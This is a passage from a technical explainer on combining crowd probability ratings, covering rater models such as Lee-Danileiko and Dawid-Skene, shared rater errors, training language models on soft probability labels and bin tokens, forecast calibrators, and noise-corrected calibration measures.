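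*Using cognitive models to combine probability estimates* (Lee and Danileiko, 2014) takes such an assumption from psychology. Its model allows for the conservatism described earlier by restricting every slope to between 0 and 1, with an expected value of 0.83 before the model is fitted to any data. A rater with that slope turns a probability of 0.80 into 0.76. The model is *hierarchical*, meaning it has parameters for individual people as well as for the questions they answer. Each person has a slope and a scatter but no shift, and the scatter applies on the probability scale instead of the log-odds scale.

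They tested the model on two sets of 40 questions, each answered by 145 paid volunteers. One set asked for percentages, such as the share of the world's population that speaks English as a first language (5%). The other asked about football, such as how often a team leading at half-time wins, with answers calculated from 6,072 matches. Because each answer is itself a proportion, one can measure an estimate's error directly, without collecting hundreds of outcomes as one would for ordinary claims.

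On the general-knowledge questions, the model's estimates were off by 0.125 on average, compared with 0.127 for the median of people's answers and 0.135 for the mean. Removing either individual scatter or slopes from the model raised its error to 0.131. With 40 questions, the model's advantage over the median is too small to show that it is better. On football, its average error was 0.128, and Lee and Danileiko report a much clearer lead over the mean and the median.

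The football result is somewhat doubtful, though, because the answer key is inconsistent. It gives a team that leads at half-time a 0.78 chance of winning and a 0.29 chance of losing, which add up to more than 1, so at least one is wrong. It also gives a team that leads after 80 minutes a 0.37 chance of losing, which seems too high.

The model was better at identifying good raters. People with a low estimated scatter were much more accurate, whereas self-rated expertise did not correlate strongly with accuracy. The estimated slopes ranged from about 0.95 down to 0.5 for general knowledge and down to 0.3 or 0.4 for football. The correction extremizes each person's answers by a different amount, but it can never make them more moderate. If most raters exaggerated, as they did about the populations of American cities, the model would tend to treat the most extreme raters as well calibrated and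 push everyone else's answers towards theirs.

### An experiment with 451,200 ratings

Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, avoided the problem of too little overlap by having 376 people each rate the probability of the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims within a time limit. The researchers knew which claims were true. With 1,200 claims in common, the rate at which any two people agreed had a standard error of at most 0.014.

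A majority vote on people's yes-or-no judgements was more accurate than individual judgements. Using the probability ratings and allowing for differences in people's accuracy and calibration improved the collective judgements significantly. The researchers could estimate each person's accuracy and miscalibration, along with the probabilities of the claims, without the known answers. But to make the collective probabilities well calibrated, they added methods that learn from those answers. This is consistent with the problem with slopes described above, since the ratings alone don't determine the scale.

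Accuracy and calibration respond differently to the number of raters. Suppose half of all claims are true and each rater is independently right 70% of the time. The majority is right 84% of the time with five raters and 98% with 25. But the share of yes votes on a true claim stays at about 70%, so as raters are added it becomes underconfident as a probability, as averages of independent clues do. A claim is 70% likely to be true if three of five raters say yes and almost 99% likely if 15 of 25 do, although the share is 60% in both cases. Unlike a plain average, a fitted rater model accounts for the number of votes.

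Weighting the raters helps most when there are few ratings per claim or when a few good raters are outnumbered. Raykar and colleagues applied their rater model to 800 pairs of sentences. A pool of 164 people had judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, with ten votes per pair. The model needed fewer people than a majority vote to reach the same accuracy. With very many raters, a majority vote averages out independent errors without any weighting, and the remaining errors are mostly shared.

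When each person has rated only a few claims, a rater who gets four out of five right might have an accuracy of 0.8 or might just be lucky. Pullin and colleagues describe a hierarchical version of the Dawid-Skene model that pulls each rater's estimated noise channel towards the group's. In earlier tests by others, it generally predicted better than the original. It adds no information beyond what the overlap between raters provides, but it stops the model from giving a rater too much weight because of a few lucky answers.

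### Errors that raters share

Lee and Danileiko explain that their model works by finding agreement. If many people give similar answers to 40 questions, the similarity is unlikely to be chance, so they must be drawing on a common source of information. The model places its estimates near those answers and treats the people who gave them as experts. This is desirable when the common source is the truth, but when it is a popular misconception, the people treated as experts are the ones who believe it.

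Suppose Ann is right 90% of the time and works alone, while Bob and Cal copy their answers from the same website, which is right 70% of the time. Bob and Cal always agree, and each agrees with Ann on 66% of claims. Putting these figures into the agreement equation gives Bob and Cal an accuracy of 100% and Ann an accuracy of 66%, which are their rates of agreement with the website. The model's answers will therefore always match the website's and be right 70% of the time, even though Ann's are right 90% of the time. Adding more claims would make the accuracy estimates more precise but would not correct them.

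Raters' errors can be related even when no one copies. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that almost all radiologists recognize an advanced cancer, so their votes agree more often than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose half the claims are easy and half are hard, and raters are right 95% of the time on easy claims and 55% on hard ones. Their overall accuracy is 75%, but the agreement equation gives 82% because raters usually agree on the easy claims. If five raters split three to two, the model gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.82. Such splits mostly occur on hard claims, though, so the majority is right only 56% of the time.

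Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, argue that the Dawid-Skene model misrepresents rating data for this kind of reason, and that this distorts any model trained on its output. They add parameters for each item, including its difficulty. This can correct the overconfidence about hard claims, but a claim that nearly everybody gets wrong still looks like an easy one.

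Shared errors also limit how much additional raters help. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of 376 ratings is no more precise than the average of three or four independent ones. A model that assumes independence will understate the standard error of that average by a factor of about ten. Its probabilities will therefore be too extreme, even if it estimates each rater's scatter correctly.

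Sometimes the votes show that the raters' errors are related. With three raters, there are three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies, so some set of accuracies nearly always fits. With four raters, there are six rates and only four unknowns, so there may be no accuracies that fit. Suppose a fourth rater, Dee, is also right 90% of the time and works alone. She and Ann agree on 82% of claims. If Bob and Cal were perfect and Ann and Dee were independent raters who were each right 66% of the time, Ann and Dee would agree on only 55%.

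So the independence assumption fails somewhere, but we can't tell where from the votes. Ann and Dee might be accurate while Bob and Cal copy from a poor source. The votes would be the same if Bob and Cal were perfect and Ann and Dee shared a misconception. To decide between these explanations, we would need to check some of the claims or find out where the four raters got their answers.

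## Training language models to output probabilities from ratings

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Anyone who trains it on ratings has to decide how to turn the ratings into a training target and how to turn the model's output back into a number. Most of this section uses one example, in which the premise is "A man is singing into a microphone" and the claim is "A man is performing on stage". People gave the claim an average probability of 0.84.

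### From a slider to a label

*Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) collected probability ratings for 61,597 sentence pairs from SNLI, a standard dataset for natural language inference. Previously, each pair had only a category (follows, contradicts or neither). Paid crowd workers saw five pairs at a time, each with its own slider, and were asked to consider the other four when setting each slider.

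The slider had 10,000 steps. A position x stood for the probability

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x-5000)}}$$

so equal movements changed the log-odds by equal amounts. With a β of 0.002, chosen here for illustration, moving from 5,000 to 6,000 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.88, while moving from 8,000 to 9,000 raises it only from 0.9975 to 0.9997. This gave people room to distinguish among claims that are all nearly certain. After pilot tests, the researchers used a different β for each half of the slider, because people had chosen much lower probabilities for some events that were only slightly less likely than even.

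Two or three people rated each pair, and the average of their answers became its label. Averaging probabilities preserves precision near 0 and 1 only where the raters agree. For example, answers of 0.05 and 0.0000003 average to about 0.025, which barely reflects how small the second answer was.

Pairs in the same category can have very different ratings. SNLI labels the claim about the stage and four other claims about the same singer as "neither". People gave "A man performs a song" a probability of 95%, "A man performing in a bar" 14%, and a claim that he is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium 0.6%.

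Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that reads text but does not generate it. BERT turns the two sentences into a list of numbers, and a final layer maps a weighted sum of these to a value between 0 and 1. They used cross-entropy loss with the average rating as the soft label, which trains the model to predict the conditional mean. Using squared error instead made no significant difference.

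On the development set, the model's mean squared distance from the labels was 0.075, almost the same as the 0.076 for a fresh panel of three people. The panel's ratings correlated better with the labels, at 0.70 against 0.64. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model is approaching human performance, but the panel is an easy standard to meet because its distance includes the noise in both its own average and the label's. If the two are about equally noisy, someone who knew the exact average rating in the whole population would have a mean squared distance of only about 0.04. The model was still far from that, and some of its errors were large. Given the premise about the elderly woman at the loom, people rated "The woman is a seamstress" 0.92 and the model gave it 0.20.

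A version that saw only the claim, without the premise, still reached a correlation of 0.41 on the test set, compared with 0.63 for the full model. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since certain claims are likely whatever the premise. But Chen and colleagues suspect a hidden bias in how people wrote the claims, which a model can exploit without comparing the claim with the premise.

The researchers also tested the categories as training data. They replaced each category in roughly 500,000 other SNLI pairs with the average rating of that category: 0.93 for "follows", 0.43 for "neither" and 0.02 for "contradicts". A model trained on these averages reached a test correlation of only 0.50, although it had about nine times as much data as the model trained on 55,517 ratings. Its predictions clustered around the three values. Training on the categories first and the ratings afterwards gave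 the highest correlation, 0.66. All these correlations measure agreement with raters, because nobody recorded whether the statements being rated were true.

### Probability bins as tokens

When asked to write down a probability, a language model tends to repeat a few common numbers, such as 10% and 75%. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give finer estimates. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and added one special token to the model's vocabulary for each bin. Given a premise and a claim, the model assigns a probability to every bin token.

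To set the target, Wang and colleagues centre a bell curve (a Gaussian) on the rating and give each bin the share of the curve that lies over it. The simplest target would be the one bin that contains the rating, but with ten bins, ratings of 0.84 and 0.86 would then have the same target. The table shows the Gaussian target for ten bins and a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Rating | Below 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.9 | Above 0.9 |
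|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.003 | 0.209 | 0.673 | 0.115 |
| 0.86 | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.673 | 0.212 |

To get a number back, they multiply each bin's probability by a score for the bin and add up the results:

$$\hat y=\sum_j f(b_j)\,p(t_j\mid x)$$

Here x is the text, t_j is the token for bin b_j, and f(b_j) is the bin's score, which we can take to be its midpoint. If the model has learned the first row exactly, the prediction is 0.65 × 0.003 + 0.75 × 0.209 + 0.85 × 0.673 + 0.95 × 0.115 = 0.84. The second row gives 0.86, so ten tokens can express differences smaller than a bin's width.

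This works only if the curve is wide enough to extend into neighbouring bins. With a standard deviation of 0.01, almost all of the curve for 0.84 falls in one bin, so the prediction is 0.85. Wang and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 100 bins with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

The training loss is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* from the target distribution q to the model's distribution p:

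$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_j q_j\log\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

The loss is zero when the prediction matches the target, and it differs from cross-entropy only by a term that does not depend on the model. For pairs that the model cannot tell apart, the best prediction is the average of their targets, which is again the mean rating except near the ends of the scale. A judge model described in a later section uses a similar loss.

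Ratings near 0 and 1 need separate treatment. With ten bins scored at their midpoints, no prediction can exceed 0.95, and a rating of 0.99 comes back as 0.946. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem for the ratings from *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* by first undoing the logistic transformation, which roughly recovers the slider positions. The calculation above would then use the position for 0.84 instead of 0.84 itself. The model therefore averages positions rather than probabilities, and, as with averages of log-odds, converting the result back to a probability generally gives a different number from the mean rating.

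The bell curve does not represent disagreement among the raters either, because its width is the same for every pair and its centre is already an average.

### Why the expected value alone is not enough

Penalizing only the squared difference between the prediction and the rating, without a target distribution, leaves the model's distribution underspecified. For a rating of 0.5, a model could put all its probability on a bin at 0.5, or half on a bin at 0 and half on a bin at 1. Both distributions have an expected value of 0.5, so both have a loss of zero.

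Either solution works for a user who only needs the expected value. But a user who reads the most probable token, which is what a language model's text output usually shows, can get 0 or 1. The spread of the distribution also no longer indicates uncertainty.

Wang and colleagues examine how this loss changes the model during training. Write s for the rating and p_i for the probability of bin i. The slope of half the squared error with respect to the bin's raw score, the number from which the model computes p_i, is

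$$(\hat y-s)\,p_i\,\bigl(f(b_i)-\hat y\bigr)$$

(Their paper has s in place of the last ŷ, apparently a slip that does not affect the conclusion.) If the prediction is too low, training with squared error raises the score of every bin above it, and among equally probable bins it raises the furthest one most. For example, if the model gives ten bins equal probabilities, it predicts 0.5. If the rating is 0.84, squared error pushes the top bin's score up about 30% harder than the score of the bin containing the rating. With the KL loss, the push on each bin is its target probability minus its current one, which is 0.573 for the bin containing the rating and only 0.015 for the top bin, so the distribution concentrates around 0.84.

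### Labels from other models and from comparisons

Human probability ratings are scarce, so Wang and colleagues added labels from four language models: Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, QwQ-32B, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each model reasoned about a premise and a claim, then stated a probability. If the highest and lowest estimates were close, the researchers kept the estimates unchanged. Otherwise, another language model read the four arguments and gave each a confidence score between 0 and 1.

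The target is then a mixture of four bell curves, with weights proportional to the confidence scores raised to a power α. Suppose there are only two estimates, 0.3 with a confidence of 0.4 and 0.8 with a confidence of 0.8. With α = 2, their weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The target has a mean of 0.7, and its small peak near 0.3 and large peak near 0.8 preserve the disagreement between the estimates, which the labels from human ratings do not.

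The researchers relied on agreement because estimates on which the models agreed were closer to human ratings. But three of the four models are Qwen models or derive from one, so they probably share errors that can't be detected by checking whether the models agree.

Comparisons were a further source of training data. One dataset records whether an extra sentence makes a claim more or less likely, and another asks which of several endings best continues a description. For a pair in which the first item should have the higher probability, the loss is

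$$\max\bigl(0,\ \delta-(\hat y_1-\hat y_2)\bigr)$$

With a margin δ of 0.1, predictions of 0.60 and 0.55 give a loss of 0.05. Predictions of 0.60 and 0.40 give a loss of zero, as do predictions of 0.99 and 0.01. Comparisons therefore train the model to order its predictions, but the scale has to come from the ratings. This loss depends only on expected values and has the same underspecification as squared error, which is why Wang and colleagues continue to train on target distributions alongside it.

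The researchers had also hoped that comparing two claims would be easier for language models than rating one, as it often is for people. They had models compare pairs of claims and computed a score for each claim from the results, much as chess ratings are computed from games. For claims in the uncertain middle range, these scores correlated less with human ratings than the probabilities the same models stated directly (0.64 versus 0.69 for one model, 0.70 versus 0.74 for another). The researchers attribute this to noise in comparisons between claims about unrelated situations.

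### Agreement with people and correct decisions

The table shows results for some of the many tasks on which Wang and colleagues tested their models. The first two rows show rank correlations with human ratings, and the others show how often the model's probabilities led to the right answer. The prompted column gives results for the better of GPT-4o and the DeepSeek version of Qwen, without fine-tuning. The other columns are for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

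| Test | Prompted model | Trained on human ratings | With synthetic labels and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain inference (ratings) | 0.699 | 0.813 | 0.812 |
| Indirect answers to yes-or-no questions (ratings) | 0.734 | 0.536 | 0.747 |
| More plausible effect of a cause | 87.7% | 86.5% | 89.3% |
| Best ending of a description | 75.4% | 75.3% | 95.7% |
| True or false, CREAK | 81.1% | 84.8% | 86.5% |
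| True or false, CSQA2 | 71.4% | 67.9% | 72.0% |
| True or false, Com2Sense | 77.9% | 73.5% | 75.6% |

The correlation of 0.81 in the first row exceeds the 0.73 reached by Chen and colleagues' panel of three people. The model therefore predicts the average of a few raters better than a few other raters do. Averaging out noise is enough to explain this, so the result doesn't show that the model's estimates are closer to the truth than people's ratings.

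The last three rows come closest to testing the model against outcomes, because their claims concern facts and common sense and have recorded answers. In these tests, a language model first wrote explanations for and against each claim. The fine-tuned model then assigned probabilities to the explanations and the links between them, and an algorithm searched for the most consistent set of truth values. Training on human ratings alone beat the prompted models on one dataset and did worse on the other two. Adding synthetic labels and comparisons improved results on all three, though the score on Com2Sense remained below that of the better prompted model. The increase from 75% to 96% in the fourth row is less impressive because the comparisons used in training came from the same dataset.

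These figures measure only how well the model ranks claims or picks the right answer, not how well its probabilities are calibrated to outcomes. Wang and colleagues report an ECE of 0.01 on ProtoQA, a set of questions with several plausible answers, but they computed it against the share of people who gave each answer. That figure is also hard to interpret without a measure of sharpness.

They add that their model's distribution over bins often has several peaks where people's opinions are divided. This is a little surprising, because the human labels don't show these divisions. The model may have learned them from similar pairs with different labels, or from the mixtures in the synthetic data.

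### What a majority label discards

Many datasets label each item with a single category based on its ratings, rather than a probability, and the model trains on that category. The table shows how this affects three invented claims.

| Ratings | Average | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers 0.6 | 0.6 | True |
| 60% answer 1 and 40% answer 0 | 0.6 | True |
| Everyone answers 1 | 1.0 | True |

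A model trained on the majority label learns to give all three kinds of claim a probability near 1. A model trained on the average rating can distinguish the third kind from the other two, but only a model trained on the whole distribution of ratings can distinguish all three.

*Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration* (ICML 2026) argues against training on averages as well as majority labels. It covers subjective tasks in which people answer on a *Likert scale*, a short series of steps such as "disagree" to "agree". It reports that models trained on the full distribution of answers are better calibrated, predict at least as well, and need much less correction afterwards. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) repeats two common objections to averaging such answers, that it blurs different opinions together and that it assumes the steps are equally far apart. It still says that both averages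 and individual distributions should be useful in practice.

These objections are weaker for probability ratings. The step from 0.2 to 0.4 has a definite meaning, unlike the step from "disagree" to "agree". If the raters are unbiased, their average rating is enough to estimate the chance that a claim is true. The full distribution is necessary only if the model is supposed to represent what people think. In the ICML paper, the improvement is in calibration to raters.

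Training on soft labels, which preserve the split of votes, does not always help much. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained the language model RoBERTa to recognize hate speech in about 52,000 posts, most of which had only a few votes. Soft labels gave slightly better calibration than majority labels and about the same classification performance. But the model was still too confident about many posts that raters disagreed on. The researchers suspect that three to five votes per post are too few.

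Their way of making soft labels may have contributed. They applied a softmax to the vote counts, so the target depends only on the difference between the counts. One vote to none, two to one and three to two all give 0.73. Suppose 70% of people would call a certain kind of post hateful. The average target for such posts is then 0.59 with one vote per post, 0.70 with three and 0.77 with five. Plain vote shares would average 0.70 in every case.

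Khurana and colleagues instead kept a model trained on majority labels and added a second one that estimates how a crowd would vote. The system declines to answer when the two are far apart. For hate speech, the second model combines small classifiers, each trained to predict the labels of one person who had labelled over 2,000 posts. For natural language inference, it is trained on ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item. They report that the system outperformed existing abstention methods on inference and was competitive with them on hate speech. It can flag items on which people are divided, but when people agree on something false, there is no disagreement for it to detect.

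Majority labels also cause harm when researchers use them only for a final correction. Tao and colleagues explain why temperature scaling with these labels understates how much raters disagree. Suppose 70% of people vote yes on an item, and a model gives yes a log-odds of 1.5, or a probability of 0.82. If the temperature is fitted to the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the temperature falls, because the label assigns yes a probability of 1. Fitting to the votes instead gives a temperature of 1.77, which lowers the model's probability to 0.70. Every disputed item therefore pulls the fitted temperature below the value that would match the raters.

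On photographs with about 51 votes per image, fitting an image classifier's temperature to majority labels gave 2.03, and fitting it to the full votes gave 3.18. Using the full votes reduced its ECE against a randomly drawn annotator from 4.3% to 1.5%. On ChaosNLI, RoBERTa's error was 10.6% with majority labels and 3.2% with the full votes. More flexible corrections did no better when fitted to majority labels.

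One randomly chosen vote per image worked as well as all 51, again giving an error of 1.5%. A temperature is a single number, so one vote on each of 5,000 images is plenty to estimate it. This result is compatible with Khurana and colleagues' call for more votes per item, because predicting which items will divide people is much harder. A model can still learn to predict this from single votes, but it needs many items.

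### Adding human forecasts to outcomes

Unlike most rating datasets, forecasting platforms provide many people's probabilities for questions that later resolve. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) used 11,355 such questions to train the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator. The questions came from Metaculus, where people state probabilities, and Polymarket, where they trade contracts whose prices serve as probabilities. A large language model first outputs a probability for a question. A much smaller model, with one billion parameters, then takes the question and this forecast as input and outputs a corrected estimate.

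The estimate is a *beta distribution*, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). The mean serves as the probability, and the width measures uncertainty about it. The model cannot learn the width from outcomes alone, because the cross-entropy loss against an outcome depends only on the mean. For example, a distribution with parameters 3 and 2 and one with parameters 30 and 20 both have a mean of 0.6 and therefore the same loss, even though their standard deviations are 0.20 and 0.07.

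Dai and colleagues therefore add a second loss, the KL divergence from the histogram of human forecasts to the beta distribution. They use a weighted mixture of five beta distributions to allow for divided opinion. On Metaculus, the histograms show how much forecasters disagree, while on Polymarket they show how much the price moved while the market was open.

All the test questions resolved after the language models' training data ended. The table shows the results when Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the first forecast. The ranking column shows how often an event that happened received a higher probability than one that did not.

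| Forecast | Brier score | ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's stated probability | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| Calibrator trained on outcomes | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.732 |
| Calibrator trained on outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 |
| Average human forecast | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.958 |

Most of the improvement comes from the outcomes, and the human forecasts add a little more. For all seven language models used as the source of the first forecast, adding human forecasts improved the ranking and improved the Brier score by 0.001 to 0.003, but it improved the ECE for only four. Since 83% of the test events did not happen, a constant forecast of 0.17 would have a Brier score of 0.141, slightly better than that of Claude's own probabilities.

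The human crowd has a far better Brier score than any of the models but a higher ECE than the corrected Claude forecasts, so again the better-calibrated forecaster is not the more useful one. Part of the crowd's lead probably comes from news that arrived while the questions were open, since the Polymarket histograms include prices up to the close of trading, whereas the calibrator receives only the question and the first forecast. Without that first forecast, the calibrator's Brier score was 0.140, hardly better than the constant forecast.

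Dai and colleagues also did a separate set of runs that is more relevant to training without ground truth. They varied the weight of the two losses and deliberately corrupted the human forecasts, again using Claude's forecasts as the input.

| Training signal | Brier score | ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 0.127 | 0.030 | 0.729 |
| Human forecasts only | 0.125 | 0.032 | 0.744 |
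| Both | 0.126 | 0.036 | 0.744 |
| Both, forecasts moved halfway to 0.5 | 0.157 | 0.174 | 0.733 |
| Both, half the forecasts replaced by random numbers | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.728 |
| Both, forecasts raised by 0.1 | 0.137 | 0.109 | 0.739 |
| Both, forecasts lowered by 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.030 | 0.740 |

Training on human forecasts alone worked as well as training on outcomes. This is direct evidence that a model can become calibrated to outcomes by learning from people's probabilities, though under favourable conditions. The crowd's forecasts for the training questions were very good, with a Brier score of 0.085, and many were made when the answer was already becoming clear. Outcomes also had some influence, because the researchers generally selected their models by Brier score on a separate set of resolved questions.

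The benefit disappears quickly when the raters are biased, as the runs with corrupted forecasts show. Moving every forecast halfway to 0.5 raised the ECE from 0.036 to 0.174 but barely changed the ranking. Replacing half the forecasts with random numbers did similar damage because it shifts the average in the same way. Either change turns an average forecast of 0.1 into 0.3. All these runs also included the outcomes in training, with the same weight as the forecasts, but this did not correct the error, since each question has only one outcome and a whole histogram of forecasts.

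Lowering all forecasts by 0.1 seems harmless, which Dai and colleagues attribute to the large majority of test events that did not happen. The same bias would probably have made the calibrator worse on questions where most events did happen.

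## Measuring and correcting calibration without outcomes

Dai and colleagues could see how much harm biased forecasts did because their test questions had resolved. Without outcomes, measuring or correcting calibration requires an assumption, such as how often raters are wrong or how good a second model is. Several methods take this approach, and their reliability depends on how accurate their assumptions are.

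### Corrected labels

Suppose raters vote yes on 10% of false claims and 80% of true ones. A model gives similar probabilities to a group of claims, which form one bin, and 45% of the votes on these claims are yes. If a share m of them is true, the share of yes votes should be 0.10(1 − m) + 0.80m, or 0.10 + 0.70m. Solving for m gives

$$m=\frac{0.45-0.10}{0.70}=0.50$$

A model that correctly states 0.50 for these claims looks 0.05 too high against the votes, while one that states 0.45 matches the votes exactly but is 0.05 too low.

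Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, turn this calculation into a measure of calibration. Let a be the share of false claims on which a rater votes yes, and b the share of true claims on which she votes yes. They replace each vote A, which is 1 or 0, with a corrected label:

$$U=\frac{A-a}{b-a}$$

In the example, a yes becomes 1.29 and a no becomes −0.14. Neither value is a possible outcome, but the corrected labels average 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones, because raters say yes to 80% of true claims and 10% of false claims. The *noise-corrected ECE* is the ordinary ECE with each bin's share of true claims replaced by its average corrected label. If several people rate each claim, one can average their corrected labels, giving less weight to the noisier ones. When half of all claims are true, a rater who says yes to 50% of true claims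 and 30% of false claims produces corrected labels with about twelve times the variance of those from a rater with rates of 80% and 10%.

Without outcomes, the correction relies on the assumption that the rates a and b are the same whatever probability the model states. This assumption often fails because claims that are hard for the model tend to be hard for people too. Suppose 70% of the claims in a bin of hard claims are true, and raters vote yes on 30% of the false claims and 60% of the true ones. Then 51% of the votes are yes, and correcting with the usual rates of 0.10 for false claims and 0.80 for true ones gives 0.59. A model that correctly states 0.70 therefore looks overconfident by 0.11.

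A worse failure can occur when the model has learned from the same kind of raters. Suppose raters vote yes on 40% of fluent false claims, so the model learns to give fluent claims high probabilities. If half the fluent claims in a bin are true, 60% of the votes are yes, which the correction turns into 0.71. A model that states 0.71 then looks perfectly calibrated but is 0.21 too high. The correction removes errors that raters make at the same rate on every kind of claim, but the errors a model learns from raters mostly depend on features of the claim, such as fluency.

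### Finding the raters' error rates

The rates a and b are usually unknown. With three or more raters, the Dawid-Skene model can estimate them from the votes alone. Hanada and Futami show that two raters are enough if one splits the claims into a group with low model probabilities and a group with high ones. The idea comes from Hui and Walter, who used it in 1980 to estimate the error rates of two diagnostic tests given to two populations.

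The six unknowns are a and b for each rater and the share of true claims in each group. The votes supply six shares, shown in the first three rows of this invented example.

| | Low-probability claims | High-probability claims |
|---|---|---|
| First rater votes yes | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Second rater votes yes | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Both vote yes | 0.128 | 0.344 |
| Both would vote yes if their votes were unrelated | 0.072 | 0.260 |
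| Excess | 0.056 | 0.084 |

The first rater's share of yes votes is 0.28 higher in the high group than in the low group, and the second rater's is 0.20 higher. Each increase equals the rater's b − a times the difference between the groups' shares of true claims. The product of the two increases, 0.056, therefore equals the product of the two raters' b − a values times the square of that difference.

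The excess in the last row arises because both raters react to the truth. In a group with a share m of true claims, it equals both raters' b − a multiplied together and then by m(1 − m). Dividing each excess by 0.056 removes the raters from the equations and leaves

$$\frac{m_{\text{low}}(1-m_{\text{low}})}{(m_{\text{high}}-m_{\text{low}})^2}=1\qquad \frac{m_{\text{high}}(1-m_{\text{high}})}{(m_{\text{high}}-m_{\text{low}})^2}=1.5$$

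Shares of 0.2 and 0.6 satisfy both equations, as do 0.8 and 0.4. The second pair implies that raters vote yes more often on false claims than on true ones, which we have to rule out by assumption. With the first pair, the first rater's b − a is 0.28/0.4 = 0.70. Her a is 0.24 − 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.10, so her b is 0.80. The same steps give a = 0.20 and b = 0.70 for the second rater.

The method works even if the model is uncalibrated, but the two groups must differ in their shares of true claims. If they barely differ, small errors in the observed shares cause large errors in the rates. The method also assumes that the two raters' votes are independent given the truth. If both raters believe the same false claims because they are fluently written, their shared errors inflate the excess.

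### How accurate the corrected measure is

Even when these assumptions hold, the noise-corrected ECE is only an estimate. Errors within a bin can cancel out. If a model is 0.1 too high on half of a bin's claims and 0.1 too low on the other half, the bin's average error is zero. Narrower bins reduce this problem but contain fewer votes, so chance affects each one more. Dividing by b − a magnifies the effect of chance, by a factor of 1.4 for rates of 0.10 and 0.80 but 5 for rates of 0.30 and 0.50. The estimated rates may also be wrong. If a were 0.15 in the opening example, the share of true claims in the bin would be 0.46 instead of 0.50, and collecting more votes in that bin would not reveal the mistake.

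Hanada and Futami prove a bound on the total error from binning, chance and misestimated rates. It implies that the estimate converges about as fast as ECE does with real outcomes, but the bound is loose. In their simulation with three raters, ten bins and 4,000 items for measuring ECE, the bound's term for chance alone is about 0.10 at 95% confidence, while the actual error averaged 0.02 or less. The bound also depends on the unknown true rates, so it isn't enough by itself to compute a confidence interval.

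The simulated raters satisfied all the assumptions. The error was largest for a perfectly calibrated model, presumably because random variation can only raise an ECE of zero. Using the same items to estimate the rates and to measure ECE, instead of splitting them, lowered the average error for that model from 0.020 to 0.013. For one of the two miscalibrated models, a majority vote worked about as well as the correction. The three raters were accurate and independent, so their majority was wrong on only 3% to 4% of items.

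### Why recalibrating to votes can do harm

Corrected labels can also be used to recalibrate a model. The simplest way is to replace every prediction in a bin with the bin's average corrected label, clipped to between 0 and 1. People often use uncorrected votes instead, which can be worse than not recalibrating.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.1 to half of all claims and 0.9 to the other half. Raters who vote yes on 10% of false claims and 80% of true ones will vote yes on 17% of the first half and 73% of the second. Recalibrating the model to their votes changes 0.1 to 0.17 and 0.9 to 0.73, which raises its expected calibration error (ECE) against the truth from 0 to 0.12. The ECE against the votes falls from 0.12 to 0, so the recalibration wrongly appears to improve the model.

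Hanada and Futami tested this on four datasets about income, credit, mortgages and medical care. They trained ordinary classifiers on the original labels, simulated two to four raters who sometimes flipped those labels, and recalibrated the classifiers using only the simulated votes. The table shows ECE measured against the original labels.

| Dataset | Before | Bins fitted to votes | Bins fitted to corrected labels | Temperature fitted to corrected labels |
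|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 0.066 | 0.092 | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| CreditDefault | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.055 |
| HMDA | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.008 | 0.044 |
| MEPS | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.024 | 0.121 |

Fitting bins to the raw votes made calibration worse on three datasets and left the fourth almost unchanged, while fitting them to corrected labels improved calibration on all four. Temperature scaling with corrected labels was less reliable and made calibration worse on MEPS. It adjusts a single parameter to minimize cross-entropy, which doesn't necessarily lower the ECE.

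These raters again followed the assumed noise model. A harder test used photographs from CIFAR-10N, each labelled by three real people, with the labels reduced to animal or vehicle. The probabilities came from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Measured against the votes, recalibrating to the votes cut the ECE from 0.028 to 0.005, and recalibrating to corrected labels raised it to 0.043. Measured against the dataset's original labels, recalibrating to the votes made calibration worse and recalibrating to corrected labels made it better. The noise-corrected ECE correctly indicated the direction of both changes, although an earlier study of these labels had found that people's errors depend on the image. That is encouraging, but few people have misconceptions about which photographs show animals, so the errors are more likely to be slips than they would be for political claims.

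### Scoring a forecast against another rater's vote

The same correction works for scores. Suppose someone states probability p for a claim, and the only thing to compare it with is another person's vote, the *reference*, whose rates a and b are known. A *surrogate scoring rule* is a formula whose average over the reference's errors equals the score one would have computed from the outcome. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a general version. For the Brier score it becomes

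$$\text{score if the reference votes yes}=\frac{(1-a)(1-p)^2-(1-b)\,p^2}{b-a}$$

$$\text{score if the reference votes no}=\frac{b\,p^2-a\,(1-p)^2}{b-a}$$

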